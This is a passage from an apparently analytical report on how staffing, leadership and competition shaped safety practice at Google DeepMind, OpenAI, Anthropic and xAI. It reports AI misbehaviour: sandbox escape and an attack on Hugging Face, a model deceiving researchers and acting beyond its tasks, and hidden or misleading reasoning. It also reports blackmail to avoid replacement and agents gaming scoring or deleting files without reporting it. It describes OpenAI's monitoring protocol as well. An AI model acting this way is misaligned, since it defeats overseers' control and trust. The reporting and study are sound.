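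The responsibility team's place in the company probably matters less than its power to stop a product, which the FDA's drug safety office lacked. As of February 2026, a forum inside Google DeepMind approved model releases. If the team has a vote there, it may lose little by moving. If it only submits test results, it depends on the forum to act on them, and the forum's members now work in a different part of the company. Google had released Gemini 4 by December 2026, but we can't tell from the release date whether anyone on the team objected.

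Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for over two years, resigned in June 2026 in protest at a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts that Turner first campaigned against Google's sales of cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers, signed a letter against the Pentagon contract, and staff in London began trying to form a union, but Google kept the contract.

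Google had responded very differently in 2018, when thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it removed from its principles in February 2025. AI researchers were even more employable in 2026 than in 2018, so if protest gives researchers influence, they should have had more of it in 2026. But by then several of Google's competitors had signed similar contracts, and managers may have expected to lose researchers to those competitors whatever they did about the Pentagon.

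### Competition as the rival explanation

The order of events helps to separate competition from changes in who ran the research.

| Date | What happened | Who led the staff concerned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dispute over the Ethical AI paper | Dean |
| February 2023 | Staff told to hold papers until Google had products | Dean |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro released without a model card | Hassabis |
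| By April 2025 | Six-month embargo and extra approvals | Hassabis |
| September 2026 | Responsibility team moves to Global Affairs | Kavukcuoglu |

The publication rules were in place well before Kavukcuoglu took over, so his appointment did not cause them. Dean and Hassabis both had doctorates and long publication records, and each tightened the rules for his own researchers. Putting a researcher in charge did not protect open publication at Google or keep Vioxx off the market at Merck.

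Competition explains the 2023 rule well, because Dean announced it three months after ChatGPT appeared and two months before the merger. It can't explain the Ethical AI dispute, which happened two years before ChatGPT. Google was already treating embarrassing findings as sensitive then, to protect its reputation, and in 2023 it began treating useful discoveries as sensitive too.

Companies responded differently to the same competition. For several years, Meta let anyone download its main models. It earned its money from advertising on its social networks and did not depend on selling access to AI, so it lost little by giving the models away. Google was in a similar position when it published the transformer, but that changed when chatbots began to threaten its search engine.

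Google DeepMind had its publication embargo by April 2025, before most of the reported reassignments of AlphaFold researchers. These reassignments look more like another result of the race to improve Gemini than a cause of the secrecy.

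## OpenAI: from research group to product company

OpenAI, whose chatbot had alarmed Google, began in December 2015 as a small non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. By mid-2025 it had about 3,000 staff, and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. For several years OpenAI apparently became less careful as engineers and product staff arrived, as we would expect if such staff make a lab less careful. But in 2026 it paused training runs and held back a new model, although there is no sign that it had gone back to being a lab of researchers.

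### Staff numbers and safety decisions

Researchers and engineers share a job title at OpenAI, so outsiders can't count them separately. The table lists what is known about the staff beside the main safety decisions, and a dash marks missing information. The headcounts for 2015 and 2019 come from company announcements, the one for 2016 from a tax filing, and the two for 2023 from press reports. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes both 2023 figures from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025.

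| Date | Staff | Known mix | Safety decision or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 9 named | Research scientists and research engineers | Founders encourage staff to publish |
| 2016 | 52 | — | — |
| 2019 | about 100 | Three areas: capabilities, safety and policy | Staged release of GPT-2 |
| December 2020 | — | — | Future founders of Anthropic leave |
| Around January 2023 | about 375 | — | ChatGPT already public |
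| July 2023 | — | — | Superalignment team starts |
| November 2023 | about 770 | — | Board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns |
| May 2024 | about 1,000 | — | Superalignment team ends |
| August 2024 | — | About 16 people on long-term safety | — |
| Mid-2025 | about 3,000 | One product team: 8 engineers, 4 researchers | Some safety tests reportedly last days |
| August 2026 | — | — | Pauses in training |
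| September 2026 | — | — | GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| November to December 2026 | — | — | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

OpenAI grew about thirtyfold between 2019 and 2025, but the table can't show how the share of engineers changed, because that column is nearly empty.

### GPT-2 and the departures to Anthropic

OpenAI's founders wanted their researchers to share papers, blog posts and code. In its April 2018 charter, however, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

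In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. It released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the largest in November. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about 12 times as many as the smallest. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

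Many researchers outside OpenAI objected to the delay. Some called it a publicity stunt, and others said it kept scientists from checking the work. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University built their own version of the largest model before OpenAI released the original.

This was real deployment caution, from a lab of about 100 people with a whole area devoted to safety. But it lost OpenAI no revenue, because GPT-2 was not a product. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to pay for computing, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The turn towards commerce therefore came before OpenAI hired most of its engineers. When GPT-3 followed in June 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it, which let the company charge users and cut off those who misused the model.

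In December 2020 Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told *Fortune* that they had believed larger models would keep getting better but that size alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal. Besides researchers, the group included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, a former journalist who worked on policy.

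Departures like these can leave a lab with fewer people worried about safety, whatever its mix of staff, but people dispute how far that happened at OpenAI. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post by Hilton, a researcher there, lists as one misconception the belief that most of the alignment staff, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, had gone to Anthropic. One critic replied that the post mainly rebutted much weaker claims than the company's critics were making.

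### ChatGPT and the board

The *New York Times* reported that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's managers, worried that a competitor might release a chatbot first, told staff to get one ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. Helen Toner, then on the board, has said the board found out from Twitter. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since developers already had access to very similar models and the company presented ChatGPT as a research preview. But the board could hardly have weighed the risks of a release it did not know about.

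OpenAI at first continued to test its models carefully after ChatGPT's success. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting it, with help from over 50 outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023. The company's publishing practices changed faster. It left GPT-4's size, data and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

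On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Executives at Xerox PARC ignored researchers who threatened to leave, but when over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff made the same threat, it worked. They used it to bring back Altman as chief executive, not to stop a product. Some were probably loyal to him or distrusted the board, which had explained very little. Many also held shares they would soon be able to sell. The episode shows that employees who are hard to replace can defeat a board with formal authority, and that this need not make a company more careful.

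### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, another researcher. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold over the four years. The team's share of the new total would be

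0.20 ÷ 5 = 4 percent

The team seems not to have received even the smaller amount. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI's Superalignment team did produce some research. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes an experiment in which the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about the size of GPT-2. The smaller model stood in for people who must one day supervise AI more capable than they are. GPT-4 did much better than the smaller model, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

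Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members of their team into other research teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had a competitor's reasons for criticising OpenAI, but *Fortune*'s account supports his claim about computing power, which was the one outsiders could best check.

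Others followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told *Fortune* in August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. In a company of 1,000, that is a fall from 3 percent of staff to under 2 percent. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it was for such systems, left in October because he wanted to publish more freely. This fits the idea that researchers value their standing outside the firm.

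OpenAI was also spending less time on safety testing. The *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automated tests had made the work faster. That may be partly true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

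Later that April, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it released the update because the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision. This could happen without anyone being indifferent to safety, because the company relied on its measurements, which covered what users liked but not what worried the testers.

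### French-Owen's account

French-Owen, who had co-founded the software company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team ended. He compared the company's beginnings to Los Alamos, with a group of scientists and tinkerers, and said it had then "accidentally" produced a hugely popular consumer product. During his year or so at OpenAI, the staff grew from about 1,000 to 3,000, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70 percent of its employees.

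If French-Owen was in the top 30 percent by length of service, roughly 900 of the 3,000 employees had been there at least as long as he had. That means about 100 of the original 1,000 had left, while about 2,100 people had joined. These figures are rounded, so the number of departures could easily be double that, but hiring still changed the company's workforce far more than departures did. Judging by Kokotajlo's count, departures appear to have changed the long-term safety staff more than hiring did.

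Many of the newcomers were engineers from Meta. Hasnain, in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes French-Owen's remark that OpenAI resembled early Meta, with a successful consumer app, immature infrastructure and "a desire to move really quickly". These engineers brought habits from a particular kind of company as well as from their profession, and engineers from a telephone monopoly or a nuclear plant might have brought different ones.

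French-Owen helped build Codex, a tool that writes and changes software. He recalled that the team took seven weeks from the first lines of code to the launch in May 2025. It had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. He listed no safety specialist, but OpenAI published a safety report on Codex at launch, so people outside the team must have worked on the risks. This was only one team, and he remembered it as unusually fast, so it is a poor guide to the mix in the whole company.

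He also thought OpenAI did more about safety than its critics supposed. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical harms such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Fewer worked on the risk that an AI might seek power or rapidly improve itself. He said OpenAI left most of this work unpublished and should share more of it.

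This contradicts the former safety staff less than it first appears. Leike and Kokotajlo were talking about future systems that people might lose control of, and French-Owen agreed that this was not the company's focus. They disagree mainly about how much that matters. One would expect a company with a very large number of users to do the practical work, because users' complaints make some hazards impossible to overlook. But French-Owen never saw the Superalignment team at work, and someone who spends seven weeks launching a product is unlikely to hear about every request for chips that managers refuse.

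### The slowdown of 2026

Concern about practical harms became harder to separate from the older worry in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own models started doing things that nobody had authorised. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. The incident involved an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online.

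Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" abilities in another model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI defines a model's abilities as critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold, but smaller ones went ahead to test the safeguards, so the response is more accurately described as slowing training than stopping it.

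OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of its models, which had covered only the work it thought riskiest. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to stop the work.

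The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue an experiment, and it lets staff stop one without first persuading an executive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. That amount rises automatically as the company runs more models, whereas the 20 percent it promised the Superalignment team in 2023 was a fixed amount that someone then had to hand over.

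Much of this work was engineering. The company had to isolate untrusted programs, split up its networks and remove shared services that an attacker could exploit. Researchers may be better at explaining why a model misbehaves, but a lab also needs people who can build a secure sandbox. Some of the engineers OpenAI hired to serve ChatGPT's users presumably had the skills for this work.

The slowdown did not last long in public. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) described new models arriving "at breakneck speed" in September. GPT-6 Astra came early in the month, and Sol and Luna followed a few weeks later. OpenAI then disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission, and again paused training of its most advanced models.

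On 28 September the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. According to Gangwar, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

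Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution than the staged release of GPT-2. GPT-6.1 Astra was an improved version of a product that customers were already paying for, competitors were selling similar products, and OpenAI gave a specific test failure as its reason. The persistence that made the model dangerous would also have helped make it useful. But it is easier for a company to give up one version than a whole product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for a better model.

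On the day of the decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. A "safety case", as used in other industries such as nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI described this as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while only staff can use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

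### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Some of OpenAI's employees did not think this was enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

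The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and others that conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

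The sources were anonymous, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills calls them researchers and employees, so we can't tell whether engineers were more or less worried than researchers. The report does show that concern persisted at OpenAI after the departures of 2020 and 2024, even though most of the workforce had arrived since. A lab apparently still has worried employees after some of them leave, perhaps because the work worries new hires too.

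### Explaining the fall and the rise in caution

Growth in engineering and product staff fits only part of this history. Testing became shorter as the company grew, but OpenAI began seeking revenue when it had about 100 people, and it rushed out ChatGPT when it had fewer than 400. Engineers seem to have arrived largely because leaders had already chosen to build products. If their numbers had been the main reason caution fell, caution should have stayed low in 2026 unless the mix shifted sharply back toward researchers. There is no sign of such a shift, but the table lacks the figures that would settle this.

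Leadership explains who made the choices better than it explains why the choices changed. Altman ran the company both when it shortened its tests and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That arrangement was in place before the slowdown. The leaders may have changed their minds. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, and OpenAI quoted him in its policy proposals. But Pachocki was responding to what the models could do. Replacing Sutskever with him can't explain much either, because both were researchers.

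Lawsuits seem to explain a different set of decisions. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It announced parental controls a week after the suit, so the two are probably connected. The pauses of 2026 concerned hacking and disobedience in models that mostly had no users yet, and they followed internal discoveries rather than court proceedings.

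Governments probably had more influence than the courts. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had published an explanation of how its practices matched new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet the President. A company expecting hard questions about safety has an obvious reason to show restraint, but OpenAI could have done so without admitting that its model had failed a test.

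The explanation that best fits the change in 2026 is stronger models and the incidents they caused. The attack on Hugging Face came first, then the tests of Astra, and the pauses followed within days or weeks. Greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's models also improved every year from 2019 to 2025 while the time for testing shrank. In 2026 there was new evidence that managers could not easily dismiss, and OpenAI already had a written rule to apply. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached the critical level. Like the limits on Shewhart's control charts, that threshold was set before anyone had a result to explain away.

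OpenAI's loss of caution looks more like a response to competition and the need for money. It hurried to release ChatGPT because a competitor might have been first, and its revised framework let it relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. By September 2026, other companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown, so waiting would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than in 2022.

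## Anthropic and xAI: two companies that dropped the distinction

OpenAI gives researchers and engineers the same job title, as Bell Labs did, but says little about it. Two other companies, Anthropic and xAI, have argued publicly that the distinction is out of date. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023, and it now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. The two companies have very different safety records. If a formal line between the two occupations did much to shape safety practice, erasing it should have pushed both companies in the same direction.

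### One title at Anthropic, "only engineers" at xAI

In *Join the team making AI safe*, a careers page from mid-2025, Anthropic told applicants that large models had dissolved the old boundary between research and engineering. It gave everyone it hired for either kind of work the title "Member of Technical Staff". But it also described its candidates as "strongly bimodal", meaning they tended to have a lot of experience in research or engineering, or very little. It therefore interviewed the two groups differently and advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers.

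Anthropic's newer careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, leaves out the shared title but repeats that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. All of the company's papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author. About half of the technical staff have doctorates, and about half had no previous experience of machine learning. These groups may overlap a good deal, since a physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a model would belong to both. The number of staff with doctorates is therefore not the number who trained as AI researchers.

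xAI dropped the distinction in a single day. On 29 July 2025 an employee, Aditya Gupta, advertised on the social network X for "researchers and engineers". NDTV reproduces Musk's reply, which called the two words a "false nomenclature" for a "two-tier engineering system" and said that xAI was deleting it that day. Musk added that "researcher" was "a relic term from academia", and that SpaceX did more important research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university labs without using such a "pretentious, low-accountability term". Gupta posted a correction, saying he was looking for "solid engineers".

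Musk's reasons were about status and accountability, not safety. Accountability could help safety, because people who are responsible for making a system work have a reason to test it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on LinkedIn, warning that a company that judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria risks "killing breakthrough innovation" (*Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, The Hans India). He argued that breakthroughs need teams with long time horizons and few demands from product managers, and gave Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as examples.

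Bell Labs is an odd example for keeping separate titles, since everyone there had the title Member of Technical Staff. It fits LeCun's main point better, because it kept its Research Area separate and counted papers when it ranked the staff. LeCun was defending innovation, so his argument doesn't depend on whether xAI's products are safe, but it also applies to safety research. A company that judges everyone by what they ship gives them little reason to spend a year studying a failure that hasn't happened yet.

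### Safety frameworks and release documents

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, from early 2026, weakened this to a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

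One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable alternative.

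xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it on 20 August, three weeks after Musk's posts. It included numerical limits, which the index's reviewers want from Anthropic too. One of them was lax, since it let xAI release a model that lied in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The reviewers also found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected a breach of a limit to the decision to release.

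The two companies differed just as much in what they published with new models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report of about 120 pages, which included the embarrassing result that in a fictional test the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. xAI released Grok 4 that July with no account of its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check that xAI had published no such account. xAI later published a short one on the same day as its framework.

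xAI is the more open company in one way. It has let people download two older Grok models, while Anthropic does not let anyone download Claude. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field, although it publishes a lot of safety research. Two companies with merged titles thus ended up with quite different publication norms.

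### Safety staff

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a number, though Anthropic named several teams, including ones for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing dangerous abilities. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

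Press reports suggest that xAI had a small safety team and lost much of it. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of the people working on safety had left within a few weeks. The following month, an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, though people who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate.

xAI was losing other staff too. Techzine's *Former Meta AI chief calls Musk’s xAI a failure* reports that the company no longer has its founders, which LeCun blames on Musk's treatment of them. LeCun now runs a competing start-up, as The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* points out. One of the founders, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start a fund that would support AI safety research, among other things. An exodus on this scale could disrupt a company's safety work whatever titles people held.

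Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Neither company publishes turnover figures for safety staff, so the two can't be compared precisely.

### Incidents

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which replies to users' posts on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that, after an update, Grok had run on faulty instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, so it repeated extremist views.

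Engineers have standard ways to prevent this kind of failure, such as trying a change on a small sample before it reaches everyone. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from changing them without a review. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions caused a worse failure. DuPont's engineers, who checked every week what people were doing about each possible fault, would have found this sloppy, so a company that calls everyone an engineer does not necessarily practise careful engineering.

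Musk's change of titles did not cause either failure, or the release of Grok 4 without documentation, because all three came before it. The missing documents appeared three weeks after the change, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dropping the word "researcher" had made xAI careless. However, a more serious incident followed around the turn of the year, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

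Anthropic's incidents have mostly involved models acting on their own. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes unauthorised actions by both companies' agents in government tests.

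The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used Claude in that attack. Yet Anthropic had earlier refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is good evidence of caution about deployment because Anthropic lost the contract over it. xAI, by contrast, is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", according to the index.

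Counts of these incidents are hard to compare. Grok posts on a public social network, where millions of people can see a mistake within minutes, while outsiders may never hear of a failure inside a lab unless the company reports it.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from published documents, news reports and the survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They judged for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them:

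area score = average of the reviewers' grades

overall score = sum of the six area scores ÷ 6

| Area | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) |

Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. xAI came seventh, down from fourth in the previous edition in December 2025. Small differences in score probably mean little. The institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

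The index has several weaknesses, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. It relies on what companies choose to reveal, which makes it hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one. The institute has to assume that official reports are true, and the index may undervalue hard-to-document qualities such as safety culture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

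Removing the area that most directly rewards openness barely changes the comparison. Without information sharing, the averages would be roughly

Anthropic: (6 × 2.66 − 3.3) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.5

xAI: (6 × 0.65 − 1.0) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.6

so the gap would still be about two points. Secrecy lowers grades in the other areas too, though, because reviewers can't give credit for tests they have never seen. xAI may therefore do somewhat more than its grade suggests.

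The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic, but Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so its connections don't all favour Anthropic. The outside reviewers set the grades, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

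### How often the models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures models directly, so it doesn't depend on what their developers disclose. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as including tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

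| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate was nearly 47 percentage points lower than Grok 4.7's, a gap much too large to attribute to chance. The gap between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra is less certain. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, also scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal gives its plausible range as 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

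The gap between Anthropic's models and Grok may not be due to Anthropic's researchers, because the gap between Google's best and worst models is even larger, at almost 55 points. Google made both, probably within months of each other, and its mix of researchers and engineers can't have changed enough in that time to explain an eightfold difference. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, so size may matter, and so may the way Google trained each one. Anthropic's own models also range from 4.1 to 14.1 percent.

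OpenAI's score suggests that a company can improve quickly. Less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had the model that cheated least. Its agents had reportedly attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, which probably made OpenAI work harder to reduce cheating.

A low score also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the models were reading. Gray Swan also has commercial ties. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A written conflict-of-interest policy covers the public tests, and OpenAI's first place is easier to trust because Gray Swan publishes its data.

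### Other differences between the companies

Anthropic and xAI show that merging titles does not by itself make a company careful or careless. They can't show whether the underlying mix of staff matters, because half of Anthropic's staff have doctorates but xAI does not publish a comparable figure. xAI's founders included well-known researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of them were still there in July 2025, when the company released Grok 4 without documentation, so a shortage of researchers at the top does not explain the omission.

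The founders' aims differed more than their training. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to make powerful models safe. Musk has warned about AI for years, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But he also thought other companies had made their chatbots too politically cautious, and wanted Grok to say what they would not. The instructions that led to the antisemitic posts followed from that aim.

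Anthropic also asks applicants for technical jobs what motivates them, and describes its mission as the "final arbiter" of its decisions. It offers to match the shares that employees donate, up to a quarter of their grant, which probably appeals to people who want to give money away. Such screening could make an engineer and a researcher at the same company more alike in their concern about risk than two engineers at different companies. But applicants soon learn which answers interviewers want, and Anthropic has published no evidence that its questions identify people who will object when it matters.

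The companies also differ in who can stop a release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its framework, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors. Even so, the company weakened its promise to pause. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, but xAI had given up that legal status by May 2024, more than a year before Musk changed the titles. The index's reviewers found that xAI's framework does not name a person with the authority to decide, or a group to advise or audit that person. Musk presumably makes the decision, since he could abolish a job title across the company with one post.

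Research kept its status when Anthropic dropped the distinction, but not when xAI did. Anthropic tells engineers that they will write papers and have as much influence on its direction as anyone else, so merging the roles gave them some of the prestige researchers already had. Musk treated that prestige as a pretence in his posts. The company's attitude to research probably matters more than a job title to an employee who wants to spend six months finding out why a model gives deceptive answers.

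## How far the older patterns carry over to frontier AI developers

DuPont, Bell Labs, Xerox and Merck relied on people for nearly all their technical work, and outsiders could often tell who did research. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, AI now writes much of the code, and many job titles don't show whether someone does research. These companies also face different laws, and their staff have found new ways to protest. Any of these differences could change how much the balance of researchers and engineers matters.

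### Job vacancies as a substitute for staff figures

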